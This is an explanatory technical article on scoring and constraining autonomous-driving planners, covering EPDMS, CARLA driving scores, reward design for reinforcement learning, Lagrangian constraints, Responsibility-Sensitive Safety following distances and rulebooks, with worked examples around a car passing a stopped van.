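EPDMS = collisions · drivable area · direction · lights · (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · lane keeping + 2 · comfort₁ + 2 · comfort₂) / 16

| Term | Possible values | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0, ½ or 1 | At-fault collisions; hitting a static object gives ½ |
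| Drivable area | 0 or 1 | Whether the car stays on the road |
| Direction | 0, ½ or 1 | Driving against the traffic direction |
| Lights | 0 or 1 | Running a red light |
| Progress | 0 to 1 | Distance along the route, divided by the distance a rule-based planner covers |
| Time to collision | 0 or 1 | Whether the car comes too close to a crash |
| Lane keeping | 0 or 1 | Fails if the car is over 0.5 m from the lane centre for more than 2 s |
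| Comfort₁ | 0 or 1 | Harsh motion, given how the car was already moving |
| Comfort₂ | 0 or 1 | Abrupt changes between one plan and the next |

The part of the score inside the brackets is an ordinary weighted sum, so its terms trade off at fixed rates. Failing lane keeping lowers the sum by 2/16, or 0.125, the same as losing 40 per cent of progress (5 × 0.4 / 16). Failing the time-to-collision check lowers it by as much as making no progress.

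Suppose that at the van the rule-based planner would cover 60 metres, CROSS fails only lane keeping, which is not a gate, and the other options fail nothing. SQUEEZE then scores 1, CROSS 0.82 and WAIT 0.69. SQUEEZE scores highest because no term measures how much room the car leaves at its side.

A parked car scores 0.69 because it passes every check except progress. Applying Knox and colleagues' comparison of crashing and idling to this formula gives an indifference point of 69 per cent, so a policy that drove perfectly in 70 per cent of scenes and crashed in the rest would average 0.70 and score higher than the parked car. Each scene lasts only four seconds. Many groups now train policies on EPDMS, though nobody proposed it as a standard for acceptable risk.

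### Waiving a penalty that the human also incurred

Gates punish some sensible driving, such as briefly entering the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle. They also punish errors in the map or the labels. Cao and colleagues therefore added a filter that compares the policy with the human who drove through the same scene. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HMAD*, write it as a formula for each term m:

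filter(m) = 1 if m(human) = 0, and m(policy) otherwise

If the recorded driver at the van had also failed lane keeping, the filter would raise CROSS from 0.82 to 0.95. The score for the same trajectory therefore depends on what one person did there. The filter also applies whether or not the human had a good reason, so where the human ran a red light, the policy may run it without penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe. Comfort between plans is exempt from the filter, according to the Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, which documents the score for an open-source driving system.

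The filter had a bug until 29 September 2025, according to a copy of NAVSIM's changelog on Gitpedia, so scores from before and after the fix are not strictly comparable.

### Current scores, and why the hard test halves them

Papers usually multiply these scores by 100. On the standard test set, navtest, the best planners now match the human driver's PDMS. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists 94.8 for the human driver. In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), Zhu, Qu and colleagues measured 94.9 for TOAD, a planner that searches for trajectories with a high predicted score. *DriveWLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an EPDMS of 90.1 with the corrected filter. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) gives an EPDMS of 90.8 for an earlier planner, Drive-JEPA.

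Cao and colleagues discourage such EPDMS results on navtest because they leave out half of the test. The official version, navhard, uses difficult scenes and has two stages. The policy first plans from real camera images. It then plans again from artificial images of places it might have reached four seconds later, up to two metres to the side of the human driver's path. The benchmark multiplies the first score by a weighted average of the second-stage scores, so a policy that scores 0.75 in both stages gets 0.56 overall.

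The highest scores on navhard are in the fifties. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached 55.5, which put it first on the public leaderboard in April 2026. Jain and colleagues raised Drive-JEPA from 41.2 to 52.2 by adding components around it. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, scored 56.6 in a leaderboard snapshot published by Cao and colleagues, but it has two advantages. It receives the true positions of other road users instead of camera images, and it supplies the reference distance for the progress term, on which it scores 100. It passed the check for comfort between plans in only about a third of scenes, but still scored higher than both because that check has a weight of 2 out of 16.

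Cao and colleagues multiply the scores from the two stages because most terms are pass or fail and because failures compound. They tested this choice on 83 planners. The two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with results from nuPlan, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. But nuPlan's score also combines multiplied penalties with a weighted average, as *NAVSIM* (2024) points out. The correlation is therefore good evidence that a test needing less computation predicts the results of a more demanding one with a similar formula. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts performance on real roads.

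### The CARLA driving score on long routes

The CARLA simulator's leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. If each infraction multiplies the score by 0.65, the first one on a complete route lowers the score by 35 points and the tenth lowers it by 0.7. Further infractions therefore have little effect on the score of a car that has already committed many.

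The score also depends heavily on the length of the route. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car that handles 84 per cent of hazardous scenarios correctly and has its score multiplied by 0.65 for each one it gets wrong. On a route of about 10 km with 90 such scenarios, the car averaged 14 infractions and a driving score of 0.6 out of 100. Each scenario multiplies the expected score by 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65, or 0.944, so the same car would average about 56 on a route with ten scenarios.

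On the long route, this car would score higher by stopping partway than by finishing. If the scenarios are evenly spaced and stopping has no penalty of its own, stopping permanently after 17 of them would earn it about 7 points on average, more than ten times its score for finishing.

### Training on route completion alone

Jaeger and colleagues also used multiplication in a training reward. Their policy, CaRL, receives this reward at each step t:

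rₜ = RCₜ · (p₁ · p₂ · …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each p is a soft factor for a rule, such as the speed limit, that the car should normally keep but may break to avoid something worse. An untrained policy will inevitably break some rules, such as those for comfort. The factors for these rules have to stay above 0, because otherwise the reward would always be 0 and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

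A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the drive, and the car loses any reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. T is a small extra penalty, 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for everything else. Jaeger and colleagues kept it small because a large penalty would discourage a policy from starting to drive early in training. A realistic crash penalty causes the same problem in a weighted sum.

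With these numbers, a car that obeys the soft rules and crashes halfway keeps about 49 points, while a parked car gets 0. The reward therefore fails the crash-versus-idle test. A policy trained on it still learns to avoid crashes, because a car that stays on the road can earn the other 50 points.

Jaeger and colleagues compared it with the reward from Roach, a 2021 system that many later ones copied. The Roach reward is a sum of terms for speed, position and orientation. Hand-written rules determine the target value for each, and the policy earns more the closer the car gets to those targets. Jaeger's team trained both policies with the same algorithm and varied the batch size, which is the number of simulated steps the algorithm uses for each adjustment of the policy. Larger batches make it practical to train on many computers at once.

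| Reward | Driving score, batch of 256 | Driving score, batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (product) | 21 | 38 |

With the small batch, the Roach reward worked better because it guides the policy at every step. With the large batch, training with it got stuck. On many routes the car did not drive at all, since a stationary car collects two of the three rewards if it is in the right place and points the right way. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that large batches smooth out the randomness that would otherwise help training get unstuck.

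The Roach reward also had a loophole at traffic lights. The target speed at a red light is 0, so a car earns the full speed reward by standing still. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one to earn the reward again. Most stopped doing this with more training, but even the final policies approached green lights more slowly than normal. CaRL closes this loophole by rewarding the percentage of the route completed, which can't exceed 100 and doesn't increase while the car waits.

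The experiment does not isolate the effect of multiplication, because the two rewards also differ in how often they give feedback and in whether hand-written rules define the right speed and position. CaRL's reward also closely resembles the driving score used for the comparison. The results support using a simple reward that matches the test, and they show that a sum of helpful hints can leave a policy stuck, but a sum without hints might have done as well as CaRL's reward.

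With 300 million training steps instead of 10 million, CaRL's driving score rose from 31 to 64, and it hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. The rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored higher than CaRL on the same benchmark, at 73. But PDM-Lite has information no real car would have about which hazardous scenario is coming, and it has special rules for some of these scenarios. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4. On nuPlan, the rule-based PDM-Closed also scored higher than CaRL, 92.1 to 90.6, in traffic that reacts to the car.

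The move to nuPlan exposed a weakness in the formula. Every nuPlan drive lasts 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route sooner. Once the route is complete, RCₜ is 0, so the soft factors have nothing to reduce and the car has no more progress to lose by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues had to add a small constant reward for every moment without a major infraction.

The paper presents its approach as an alternative to Gigaflow's random weights, because a single reward for progress leaves fewer trade-offs to tune. Its best model scored 93.1 on nuPlan in reactive traffic after a billion training steps, and Gigaflow scored 93.8 after a trillion. But the two used similar amounts of computation in total, because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster.

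### Do people agree with the score?

Trained human drivers should score close to 1 on a measure of good driving, but *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that their EPDMS on navtest is 0.90. This score must have been calculated without the filter, which would waive the humans' own lane-keeping failures. The drivers almost never caused a collision or left the road. They lost most of their points on progress and lane keeping, averaging 0.87 on each, because they slowed down out of caution or moved over to leave room for something.

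Song and colleagues then tested whether EPDMS matches a person's choice of trajectory. They paired human trajectories with alternatives from a fixed library and had an annotator choose the better one in each of 1,166 test pairs. EPDMS matched the annotator's choice in 41 per cent of them, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The researchers had looked for pairs on which disagreement was likely, so the figure does not apply to ordinary driving. In 503 of the pairs, the trajectories differed only in progress, and the human trajectory made less. EPDMS prefers more progress when everything else is equal, so it could agree with the annotator only where the annotator rejected the human trajectory, as happened in 199 pairs (40 per cent). In the other 663 pairs, one trajectory kept to its lane better and the other made more progress. The annotator chose the human trajectory in 92 per cent of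 these, whether the human had left the lane to keep going or had stayed in it and gone more slowly. No fixed trade-off between lane keeping and progress can reproduce that pattern; the trade-off would have to vary with the scene.

The paper's main author, who knew what the study was about, annotated the pairs, and the team discarded those that were too ambiguous to judge. A second, independent annotator would have shown how much of the disagreement was personal taste.

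As a replacement, Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to choose between trajectories. Its choices matched the annotator's 76 per cent of the time, but always choosing the human trajectory would have matched 78 per cent of the time. The model's input did not identify the human trajectory, but the training labels for the lane-keeping pairs simply marked the human one as better. The model may therefore have partly learned to recognise human driving rather than good driving.

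The Rater Feedback Score, which comes with Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving, uses human judgement more directly. Experts grade up to three possible trajectories for each scene, and a policy's trajectory gets a score based on the closest one. This allows more than one good answer, but the grading is expensive. Song and colleagues also object that no public guideline explains the difference between a 7 and an 8.

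*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two loopholes in using this score as a training reward. The score checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so the path in between can wander. It also counts only the best match, so a policy can learn to copy whichever highly graded trajectory is easiest to imitate. The researchers closed the first loophole by checking the position every second. For the other, they combined all the graded trajectories using fixed weights based on the experts' grades, so the policy cannot influence the weights. They kept the original score for the final evaluation.

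### What happens when policies train on the score

Training on a composite score can work well. In *HAD* (2026), a model reached an EPDMS of 62.6 when trained on a distance-based reward and 87.8 when trained on PDMS. Giving the model a separate signal for each term, instead of one combined number, raised its EPDMS to 88.6. Wang and colleagues also separate the terms when they train DriveWLA, because it can be hard to tell from a single number which part of the driving was good or bad.

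Other groups build the score deeper into their systems. *Drive-JEPA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses EPDMS to select extra example trajectories for each training scene and to train the part of the planner that picks the final trajectory. Jain and colleagues note that the published version of that planner also runs the benchmark's comfort check before choosing a plan, a step they left out of their own experiments. The planner in *Driving on Registers* predicts each term of the score and combines the predictions with its own weights, including 15 for progress and 10 for collisions. Its designers adjusted these weights, with the benchmark organisers' permission, on scenes that overlap with the test set. Each of these steps can raise a score without improving driving outside the benchmark.

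Zhu and colleagues looked for direct evidence of this by comparing planners before and after optimisation. PDMS has no term for driving direction, so they built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on every term in PDMS, with one in each pair travelling the wrong way. The wrong-way trajectories covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, and the average difference in score was 0.00002.

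Reinforcement learning on PDMS made some planners worse on measures that the score leaves out. For the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive, PDMS rose from 86.3 to 90.5, while compliance with the driving direction fell from 98.0 to 96.7 and lane keeping fell from 86.0 to 80.2. Its planned paths also became much less smooth. PDMS's comfort term did not capture this, partly because a simulated controller smooths the plan before the benchmark scores it. Across all the planners, only 0.14 per cent of cases failed the comfort check.

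The planner NoRD improved on nearly every measure, including direction and lane keeping, as its PDMS rose from 73.8 to 84.6. NoRD can choose only from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, and it started from a low score with more room to improve. So optimising an incomplete score does not always worsen the behaviour it omits, though nothing in the score prevents that harm.

Adding terms to the score helps reveal such problems. On the two-stage navhard test, which includes direction, lane keeping and comfort between plans, reinforcement learning brought no clear gain for either version of ReCogDrive, but NoRD still improved. *DriveReward* (2026) instead extends the training reward with a learned model that grades whether the car follows its navigation command and obeys the law.

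Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could help or hurt a planner depending on how the simulated car carried out its plans, a problem that adding terms to the score would not fix. In 288 difficult scenes, they let each planner make a new plan every half second and changed only how the car carried out the plans. When a controller steered the car along each plan, as in NAVSIM, reinforcement learning raised the smaller ReCogDrive's PDMS from 58.0 to 79.8. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, the same training lowered it from 68.8 to 45.2. For another planner, Qwen-Drive, training cut the number of times the car left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller but raised it from 26 to 111 without it.

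The researchers could not say which part of the controller's smoothing made the difference, but Qwen-Drive's plans show one way a policy can look better when judged on a single plan than when it drives. In an earlier set of runs without the controller, the car slowed down in 83 per cent of the trained policy's plans. Half a second later, the next plan typically set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for that moment, by about 2 m/s on average. The car kept postponing the braking it had planned, and in some scenes it ran off the road at a junction.

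## How do hard limits work, and what if no option meets them?

A gate takes effect only when a trajectory breaks its rule, so a gate on collisions hardly registers a crash risk of 1 in 10,000. A hard constraint can limit the risk itself. The designer chooses one quantity to maximise and sets limits on the others. For the car behind the stopped van, the problem could be

maximise progress(τ), subject to collision risk(τ) ≤ d and time over the line(τ) = 0

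The planner discards every trajectory that exceeds a limit and picks the remaining one that makes the most progress. The designer no longer has to decide how many metres of progress would offset a collision, only how much risk, d, is acceptable.

| Limit on collision risk | Line rule | Options left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | No crossing | WAIT | WAIT |
| 1 in 5,000 | No crossing | WAIT, SQUEEZE | SQUEEZE |
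| 1 in 50,000 | None | WAIT, CROSS | CROSS |
| 1 in 5,000 | None | All three | SQUEEZE |

Risk below the limit has no effect on the choice. In the last row, the car chooses SQUEEZE over CROSS for a ten-metre advantage, despite ten times the risk. A designer who cares about that difference has to tighten the limit or also put a weight on the risk below it. The limit also covers only a single pass. A car that passed 50 vans a day, with a collision risk of exactly 1 in 50,000 each time, would hit one about every 1,000 days.

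### When every option breaks a limit

Suppose now that another car is approaching fast from behind, and that waiting behind the van carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. WAIT and SQUEEZE exceed the stricter risk limit, and CROSS breaks the line rule, so no option meets both limits. Mathematicians call such a problem infeasible. A solver can only report that no solution exists, but the car still has to do something.

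Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that every added constraint makes this more likely. They describe a common remedy, the slack variable, which is the amount by which a trajectory exceeds a limit. The planner may use slack, but at a very high cost. With slack ξ₁ on risk and ξ₂ on the line, the problem becomes

maximise 0.1 · progress − M₁ξ₁ − M₂ξ₂, subject to collision risk ≤ 1/50,000 + ξ₁, time over the line ≤ ξ₂, and ξ₁, ξ₂ ≥ 0

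Let M₂ be 1,000 points per second over the line. The choice then depends on M₁:

| M₁ | WAIT | SQUEEZE | CROSS | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | −9,800 | −794 | −3,995 | SQUEEZE |
| 1 billion | −980,000 | −79,994 | −3,995 | CROSS |

The choice switches at an M₁ of about 50 million. So the problem of choosing weights returns, but only when the car has to break some limit. If nobody is approaching from behind, WAIT needs no slack, scores 0 and wins in both rows. This requires the slack penalties to exceed anything the car could gain. If M₂ were below 1.25 points per second, the car would cross the line even when waiting met every limit.

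Very large costs also cause a numerical problem. Gerdes and Thornton warn that when some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the calculation can produce abrupt or extreme steering and braking.

Instead of relying on slack, a designer can also write a specific fallback for when a limit is broken. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum distance to the vehicle in front, equal to the car's speed times a time gap from a table. If another vehicle cuts in and the distance falls below that minimum, the car must restore it at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless the situation calls for an emergency manoeuvre.

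### Limits on an average

In reinforcement learning, a policy's score is an average over many drives, and the usual way to add limits is to put them on averages too. In a constrained Markov decision process, the aim is to find the policy π with the highest average reward, J_R(π), among those whose average cost, J_C(π), is no higher than a limit d. The cost could be the number of collisions per drive. Most methods merge the two into one score using a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

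L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum with λ as the weight on the cost, but here the training algorithm sets λ. After each batch of drives, it compares the average cost with the limit d. If the cost is above d, the algorithm raises λ, so the next policy update penalises the cost more heavily. If the cost is below d, it lowers λ, so the next update gives relatively more weight to reward.

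Suppose a policy meets the stopped van thousands of times during training, with no car approaching from behind. Progress and time over the line count as they did in the weighted sum, and the policy has to keep its average collision risk at or below 1 in 50,000. With λ at 0, the policy squeezes past every time. Its risk is five times the limit, so λ rises. At about 33,000, the value of W at which the weighted sum switched, CROSS starts to score higher than squeezing past. A policy that always crossed would have half the permitted risk, so λ would fall again.

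The best policy under this limit squeezes past one van in nine and crosses the line at the other eight:

(1/9) · (1/10,000) + (8/9) · (1/100,000) = 1/50,000

The average risk exactly meets the limit, but one pass in nine carries five times that risk. Under a limit on average risk, a policy can offset dangerous passes with safe ones.

In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) argued that neither weighted rewards nor Lagrange multipliers guarantees that a car always keeps to its limits. They instead restricted the actions that the policy can choose from. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found that limits on averages leave the probability of unsafe states too high for driving, and they added short-term limits to the long-term ones.

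Another response is to replace the single multiplier with a state-dependent one, λ(s), so that dangerous situations get a higher weight than harmless ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls single-multiplier methods "fundamentally ill-equipped" for limits that must hold in every state. But if every available action breaks the limit, as with the fast car behind, no value of λ(s) can bring the car back within it. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses λ(s) to measure how safe a state is, and treats values above a set threshold as infinite.

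A third method corrects the policy's output. At every step, the safety layer in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) changes the policy's proposed action to the closest one that meets the limit. It relies on a learned linear estimate of the cost, so the corrected action may still break the limit if the estimate is wrong.

Limits can also apply to things other than safety. *Beyond Policy Support* limits how far a new trajectory may depart from the interactions between cars in its recorded data. Ideally, this limit would hold in practically every case, not just on average. Checking that directly would be impractical, so training uses an estimate.

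### Training towards 99 per cent compliance

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared self-adjusting weights with fixed weights and gates on NAVSIM in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They started with a vision-language model already trained on recorded driving. For each scene, the model proposed a group of trajectories, and training favoured those that did better than the group's average. The main reward was the averaged part of EPDMS. The limits allowed at most 1 per cent of trajectories to cause a collision, 1 per cent to leave the drivable area and 1 per cent to drive against traffic.

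These are the results for the first stage of the navhard test, all out of 100:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3 | 78.9 | 83.6 | 65.1 |
| EPDMS as the reward (gates) | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.4 | 61.2 |
| Fixed weights, tuned by hand | 93.2 | 76.5 | 89.0 | 62.3 |
| Self-adjusting weights | 95.7 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 77.4 |

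With gates or fixed weights, the car made more progress than after imitation alone but caused more collisions. With self-adjusting weights, it made four points less progress but left the road far less often. The weights shifted during training as intended. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the policy mainly learned to stay on the drivable area. Around step 2,500, it was better at this but was colliding more often, and the weight on collisions rose sharply.

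Even so, the policy missed the 99 per cent target on all three limits, though it came close on driving direction, at 98.9. In the harder second stage, compliance was 85.3 per cent for collisions, 83.0 for the drivable area and 89.7 for direction. The limits are training targets rather than hard constraints on the road, because the training algorithm adjusts the multipliers using training scenes and does not guarantee that the policy will comply as well in new ones.

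An older constrained method, PPO-Lagrangian, avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6 per cent of first-stage scenes but scored only 72.1 for progress. Its EPDMS was 73.7 in the first stage, lower than the new method's, and 53.6 in the second, higher than the new method's 51.6. So most of the gain seems to come from setting limits rather than from the algorithm that enforces them.

The algorithm divides scores by their spread within each group, and the order of this step affected how well the multipliers worked. Adding the reward and penalties together before dividing changed how much each part counted, and drivable-area compliance stopped at 88.7 per cent even with its multiplier near the maximum. Dividing each part by its own spread before applying the multipliers produced the 92.8 per cent in the table.

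Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) take a different approach to the same conflict in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*. Their algorithm calculates one policy update for efficient driving and another for safety, then combines them so as to reduce the conflict between them. They report almost no violations in simulated multi-lane traffic.

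### Moving the limit out of the learned part

Rare accidents are a problem for methods that learn from averages. Suppose a drive has an accident with probability p and then scores −r, while every other drive scores between −1 and 1. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) shows that r must be much larger than 1/p for the policy to learn to avoid accidents, and that the variance of the score is then roughly pr². If p is one in a billion and r is 10 billion, the variance is about 100 billion, compared with at most 1 for drives without accidents. Training would also take about a billion drives, on average, to include a single accident.

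The paper's solution is to learn only part of the policy. The learned part chooses what the paper calls desires, which are a target speed, a position across the road, and whether to give way to each nearby car. A conventional planner turns the desires into a cost and minimises it under hard constraints, such as staying on the road and keeping away from the predicted positions of other cars. Poor choices by the learned part can therefore reduce comfort or progress, but they cannot override the constraints.

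*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out a general version of such constraints, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. The definition of RSS does not depend on how a planner works, so engineers can apply the same limits to a neural network or a set of hand-written rules.

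RSS aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash, which its designers present as an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It does not guarantee that the car will never crash, because a car in the middle of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it all steer into it. The designers start from five common-sense rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

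### The safe following distance

The first rule requires enough distance to stop if the car in front brakes hard. RSS calculates this distance from the worst case that it treats as reasonable:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead)

If the result is negative, the required distance is 0. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_own or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_lead. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

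Take two cars at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², then

d_min = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 m

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 25.7 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | Instant stop | 39.8 m |

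If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² rather than 4, the required gap shrinks from 1.7 seconds to 1.0. The car may therefore drive much closer, but it has to brake harder when the gap closes.

If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response, which means braking at b_own or harder, once the response time has passed, until the gap is safe again. This prevents a rear-end collision because the gap was still just long enough for the car to stop when the danger began. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short, so it covers a drive of any length. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with a machine-checked proof for cars travelling one behind another.

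RSS also handles the infeasible case at the van, but by assigning responsibility. The approaching driver must keep a safe distance, so the waiting car does not break any limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered also requiring a front car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind. That car might then have to accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the car ahead at the same time. Without that requirement, each car ahead sets a maximum acceleration, and obeying the lowest maximum satisfies them all.

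The fifth rule still requires the waiting car to avoid a collision if the approaching driver does not brake, provided that it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. None of the five rules mentions a solid line. Whether the car may pull out past the van depends on the sideways distances that RSS requires, which the model calculates with a separate formula.

Contradictions can still arise where two routes cross or merge, because keeping a safe position relative to a car on one route can conflict with doing so relative to a car on the other. The 2017 paper adds definitions for these cases, including which route has priority.

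### Who chooses the numbers?

The formula gives a definite answer only after someone chooses the response time and the braking values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose them, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. If b_lead is too low, the front car may brake harder than b_lead. If b_lead is very high, the car has to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, and traffic cannot flow normally.

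Regulators had settled very little of this when the standards body IEEE (2022) published an overview of its planned standard, IEEE 2846. The overview found two precedents. A German regulation let automated cars assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The United Nations lane-keeping regulation classified any braking by the system at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Using the German figure for b_lead raises the safe distance in the example from 25.7 to 28.5 metres.

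IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that developers have to consider in each kind of situation. When the car is following another vehicle, for instance, developers must assume some maximum for how hard that vehicle brakes. When the car is driving beside another road user, they need maximums for that road user's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. The standard gives symbols for these maximums but not values.

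The candidates can be far apart. A literature review that accompanied the standard found average walking speeds of about 1.5 m/s at crossings and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for people running across a junction. Over two seconds, that is the difference between covering 3 metres and almost 25. A car that allowed for the higher speed at every kerb would hardly be able to drive through a town.

IEEE's working group, which published the standard in April 2022, says it does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice from 2024, gives developers methods for finding and validating values, so they still largely choose the values themselves.

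### Objections to RSS

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes the most detailed technical criticism. The equations need correct measurements of speeds, distances, the road and the brakes, which vary on a real road and are partly unknown. Suppose the rear car in the example expects to brake at 4 m/s² and leaves 25.7 metres. If a wet patch reduces its braking to 3 m/s², it would need 36.4 metres, even though both drivers may have followed the rules until the road changed. The car could always allow for bad surfaces, but then it would leave long gaps on dry roads too. The paper concludes that it is hard to be sure the car is safe while still letting it drive acceptably.

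RSS's supporters have replied mainly by defending its usefulness. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that authorities can tune the values to the place where the car drives, and says the values set the "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". *Vision Zero* (2019) requires the model to allow agile driving as well as provide a guarantee that holds if everyone complies. The trade-off between safety and traffic flow remains, but RSS expresses it in a few numbers that people can inspect and dispute.

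The 2017 paper proposes addressing the measurement problem with independent sensing systems that check one another. Later researchers have changed the rules. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites versions that account for uncertain perception and others that let a car swerve as well as brake. A proof of the following-distance rule remains valid even when the sensors are wrong, but the rule protects the car only while the measurements and assumed values are right.

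### Collisions as constraints, traffic law as costs

Gerdes and Thornton consider the earlier question of whether a duty should be a constraint at all. They compare constraints to ethical theories based on duties, and costs to theories that judge actions by their consequences. In their proposal, avoiding collisions is a constraint, while traffic law is a cost to weigh against progress and smooth driving. If the car cannot avoid every collision, slack costs prioritize avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects.

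They put collisions in the first group because nobody would accept a car hitting a pedestrian to avoid turning sharply. They also prefer a rule against collisions to one against injuries, because a car can classify objects reasonably well but cannot reliably predict how badly a crash would hurt someone.

Gerdes and Thornton treat traffic law as a cost because human drivers already do. People drive slightly above the speed limit, roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. Gerdes and Thornton admit that programming a car to bend the law is unsettling, but they think people may not accept automated cars that hold up traffic by rigidly following every rule.

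In a simulation, a car encountered an obstacle in its lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. With hard limits at the edges of the lane, the car stopped and stayed there, so it and the obstacle together blocked the traffic behind. When the limits were soft, the car could pass on the left where overtaking was allowed, or use the shoulder.

In the stopped-van example, suppose the collision limit is 1 in 50,000 and the car loses 0.5 points for each second it spends over the solid line. The limit rules out SQUEEZE, WAIT scores 0 and CROSS scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the car crosses. If the designer raises the line penalty above 1.25 points per second, the car waits. In the pure weighted sum, with W at 50,000, raising the penalty to 1.2 made the car squeeze past the van. That can't happen here, because the limit rules out SQUEEZE whatever the line penalty is.

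This result depends on writing the constraint in terms of risk. Gerdes and Thornton instead describe it as keeping the car to paths that avoid obstacles, and a path 0.3 metres from the van avoids the van. Under that wording, SQUEEZE would be allowed and score 6, twice as much as CROSS. To rule out SQUEEZE, the constraint needs to set a minimum clearance or limit the probability of a collision.

The line may also be solid because drivers cannot see far enough ahead to overtake. Gerdes and Thornton would keep the penalty for crossing high in such places, however much the car would gain. A good estimate of the collision risk could also stop the car from crossing. If a bend hid the oncoming traffic and raised the risk of CROSS to 1 in 10,000, the collision limit would exclude it and the car would wait. But the car would have to recognise how much of the road the bend hides, whereas the painted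 line already marks the stretch as dangerous.

Red lights fit the proposal less well. If running one loses the car 50 points and each metre of progress earns 0.1, the car will run the light on an empty road whenever that gains it more than 500 metres. Gerdes and Thornton's examples of ordinary drivers bending the law involve speed limits, stop signs, lane markings and the shoulder. The only vehicles they mention running red lights are police cars and ambulances.

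## Can driving rules be ranked instead of weighted?

If running a red light only adds a penalty, enough progress can outweigh it. Ranking red lights above progress prevents this trade-off, because the designer sets only the order of the terms, not how much one is worth relative to another.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues set out the version of this idea that later researchers have built on. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and used rulebooks to specify how its cars should behave.

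### How a rulebook compares two trajectories

Each rule in a rulebook is a violation measure, a function r that gives every trajectory a number, which is 0 if the trajectory complies fully and grows as the violation gets worse. Many rules come from traffic law, but comfort, progress and local driving habits can be rules too. The rulebook also ranks its rules by priority, but this order can be partial, so the designer may leave some pairs unranked.

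Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

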